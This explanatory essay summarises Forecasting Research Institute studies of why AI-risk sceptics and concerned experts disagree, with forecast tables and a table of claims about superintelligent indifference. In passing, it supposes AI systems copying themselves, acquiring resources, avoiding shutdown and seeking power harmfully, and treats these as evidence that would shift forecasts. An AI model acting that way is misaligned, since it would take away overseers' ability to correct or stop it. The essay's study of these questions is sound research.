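In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tested how far argument could reduce disagreement about AI risk. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 11 sceptics and 11 people who were concerned, as they report in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting events, and two were experts. The concerned group were all experts, recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in the effective altruism movement.

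The participants spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and arguing, including about 35 hours of moderated video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31. The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
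|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

Little of even this small change came from the discussions. Six of the concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them cited the reaction of governments and the public to AI. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap between them.

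Both groups thought it about 90 per cent likely that AI would outperform humans at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100. The sceptics gave a 30 per cent chance of some very bad outcome from AI within the next thousand years, such as extinction or a halving of the population, and the concerned group gave 40 per cent. They differed more about when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future. The sceptics' median date was 2450, and the concerned group's was 2045. They also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop goals that might lead to extinction, which is close to the question of whether a superintelligence would care about humans.

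Rosenberg and colleagues asked what evidence by 2030 would change people's minds. Some of the best evidence would be whether METR, an organisation that tests advanced AI, or a similar group found that a system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Such a finding would make the sceptics more worried, and its absence would make the concerned group less worried. Even so, the researchers expected that settling this question would only narrow the gap between a typical pair from the two groups from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. Other evidence tended to matter to only one side. The sceptics would be swayed more by lethal technologies or harmful power-seeking by real systems, and the concerned group by progress in alignment research. Members of both groups would also be swayed if their own peers changed their minds.

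An illustration in the report shows why hardly any evidence would bring concerned people and sceptics into agreement. A concerned person who starts at 25 per cent might drop to 6.2 per cent after very reassuring news, and a sceptic who starts at 1 per cent might rise to 3.37 per cent after very alarming news. Both would have changed their minds a great deal, and the sceptic would still be less worried.

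The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* attributes part of the gap between the groups to the sceptics' lower trust in theoretical arguments with many steps. One reader thought this lower trust was justified, because long arguments about the future are usually wrong and this one had not persuaded people selected for their good predictions. But most evidence of forecasters' skill comes from questions about events no more than two years away.

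It also isn't obvious whose argument has more steps. Another reader noticed that the concerned group's summary began by claiming that survival requires many things to go right. If ten independent events each have a probability of 0.8, the chance that all ten happen is about 11 per cent. That is the chance of extinction if ten such things must go wrong for humanity to die out, but the chance of survival if ten must go right for humanity to survive. As with counting goals, the conclusion depends on how someone divides up the possibilities before calculating.

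An earlier and larger tournament had much the same result. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that specialists and superforecasters debated for four months, with incentives to share their best arguments, and neither side changed the other's views much. Researchers who collaborate with their opponents on ordinary scientific questions seem to change their minds a little more often. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34 per cent reported that someone's beliefs had shifted, 24 per cent reported no shift, and about 41 per cent said it was complicated. These researchers could often run a study together, but nobody can yet run one on a superintelligence.

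### Which claims need evidence

The table sorts the main claims on this question by what it would take to establish them.

| Claim | Status | Reason, assumption or missing evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing about people doesn't imply caring about them | Settled by argument | A skilled torturer knows a great deal about his victim |
| More intelligence can't separate two explanations that give the data the same probability | Settled by argument | Bayes' theorem leaves their odds unchanged |
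| Behaviour alone doesn't determine what people want | Settled by argument | Opposite goals with opposite ways of pursuing them fit equally well |
| The number of goals that omit people doesn't give the probability of indifference | Settled by argument | Different ways of counting give opposite answers |
| A superintelligence could understand people and give them no weight | Settled given an assumption | Understanding means prediction and doesn't include sharing feelings |
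| It would know that humans exist | Settled given an assumption | It learns from human writing, or people regularly affect its results in ways it can detect |
| It would treat people as agents | Settled given an assumption | Its computing power is limited, and no cheaper description predicts people as well |
| A weight of a millionth would be enough for it to spare us | Settled given an assumption | The weight is on existing people's survival, sparing them uses less than a millionth of what it values, and it is already in control |
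| Training on human writing and kind behaviour produces concern | Open to evidence only | Tests that separate concern from trained answers |
| Concern would last as the system became more capable | Open to evidence only | Observations of systems as their abilities and opportunities grow |
| A superintelligence would probably be indifferent | Open to evidence only | Knowledge of how people will build it and which goals that process tends to produce |
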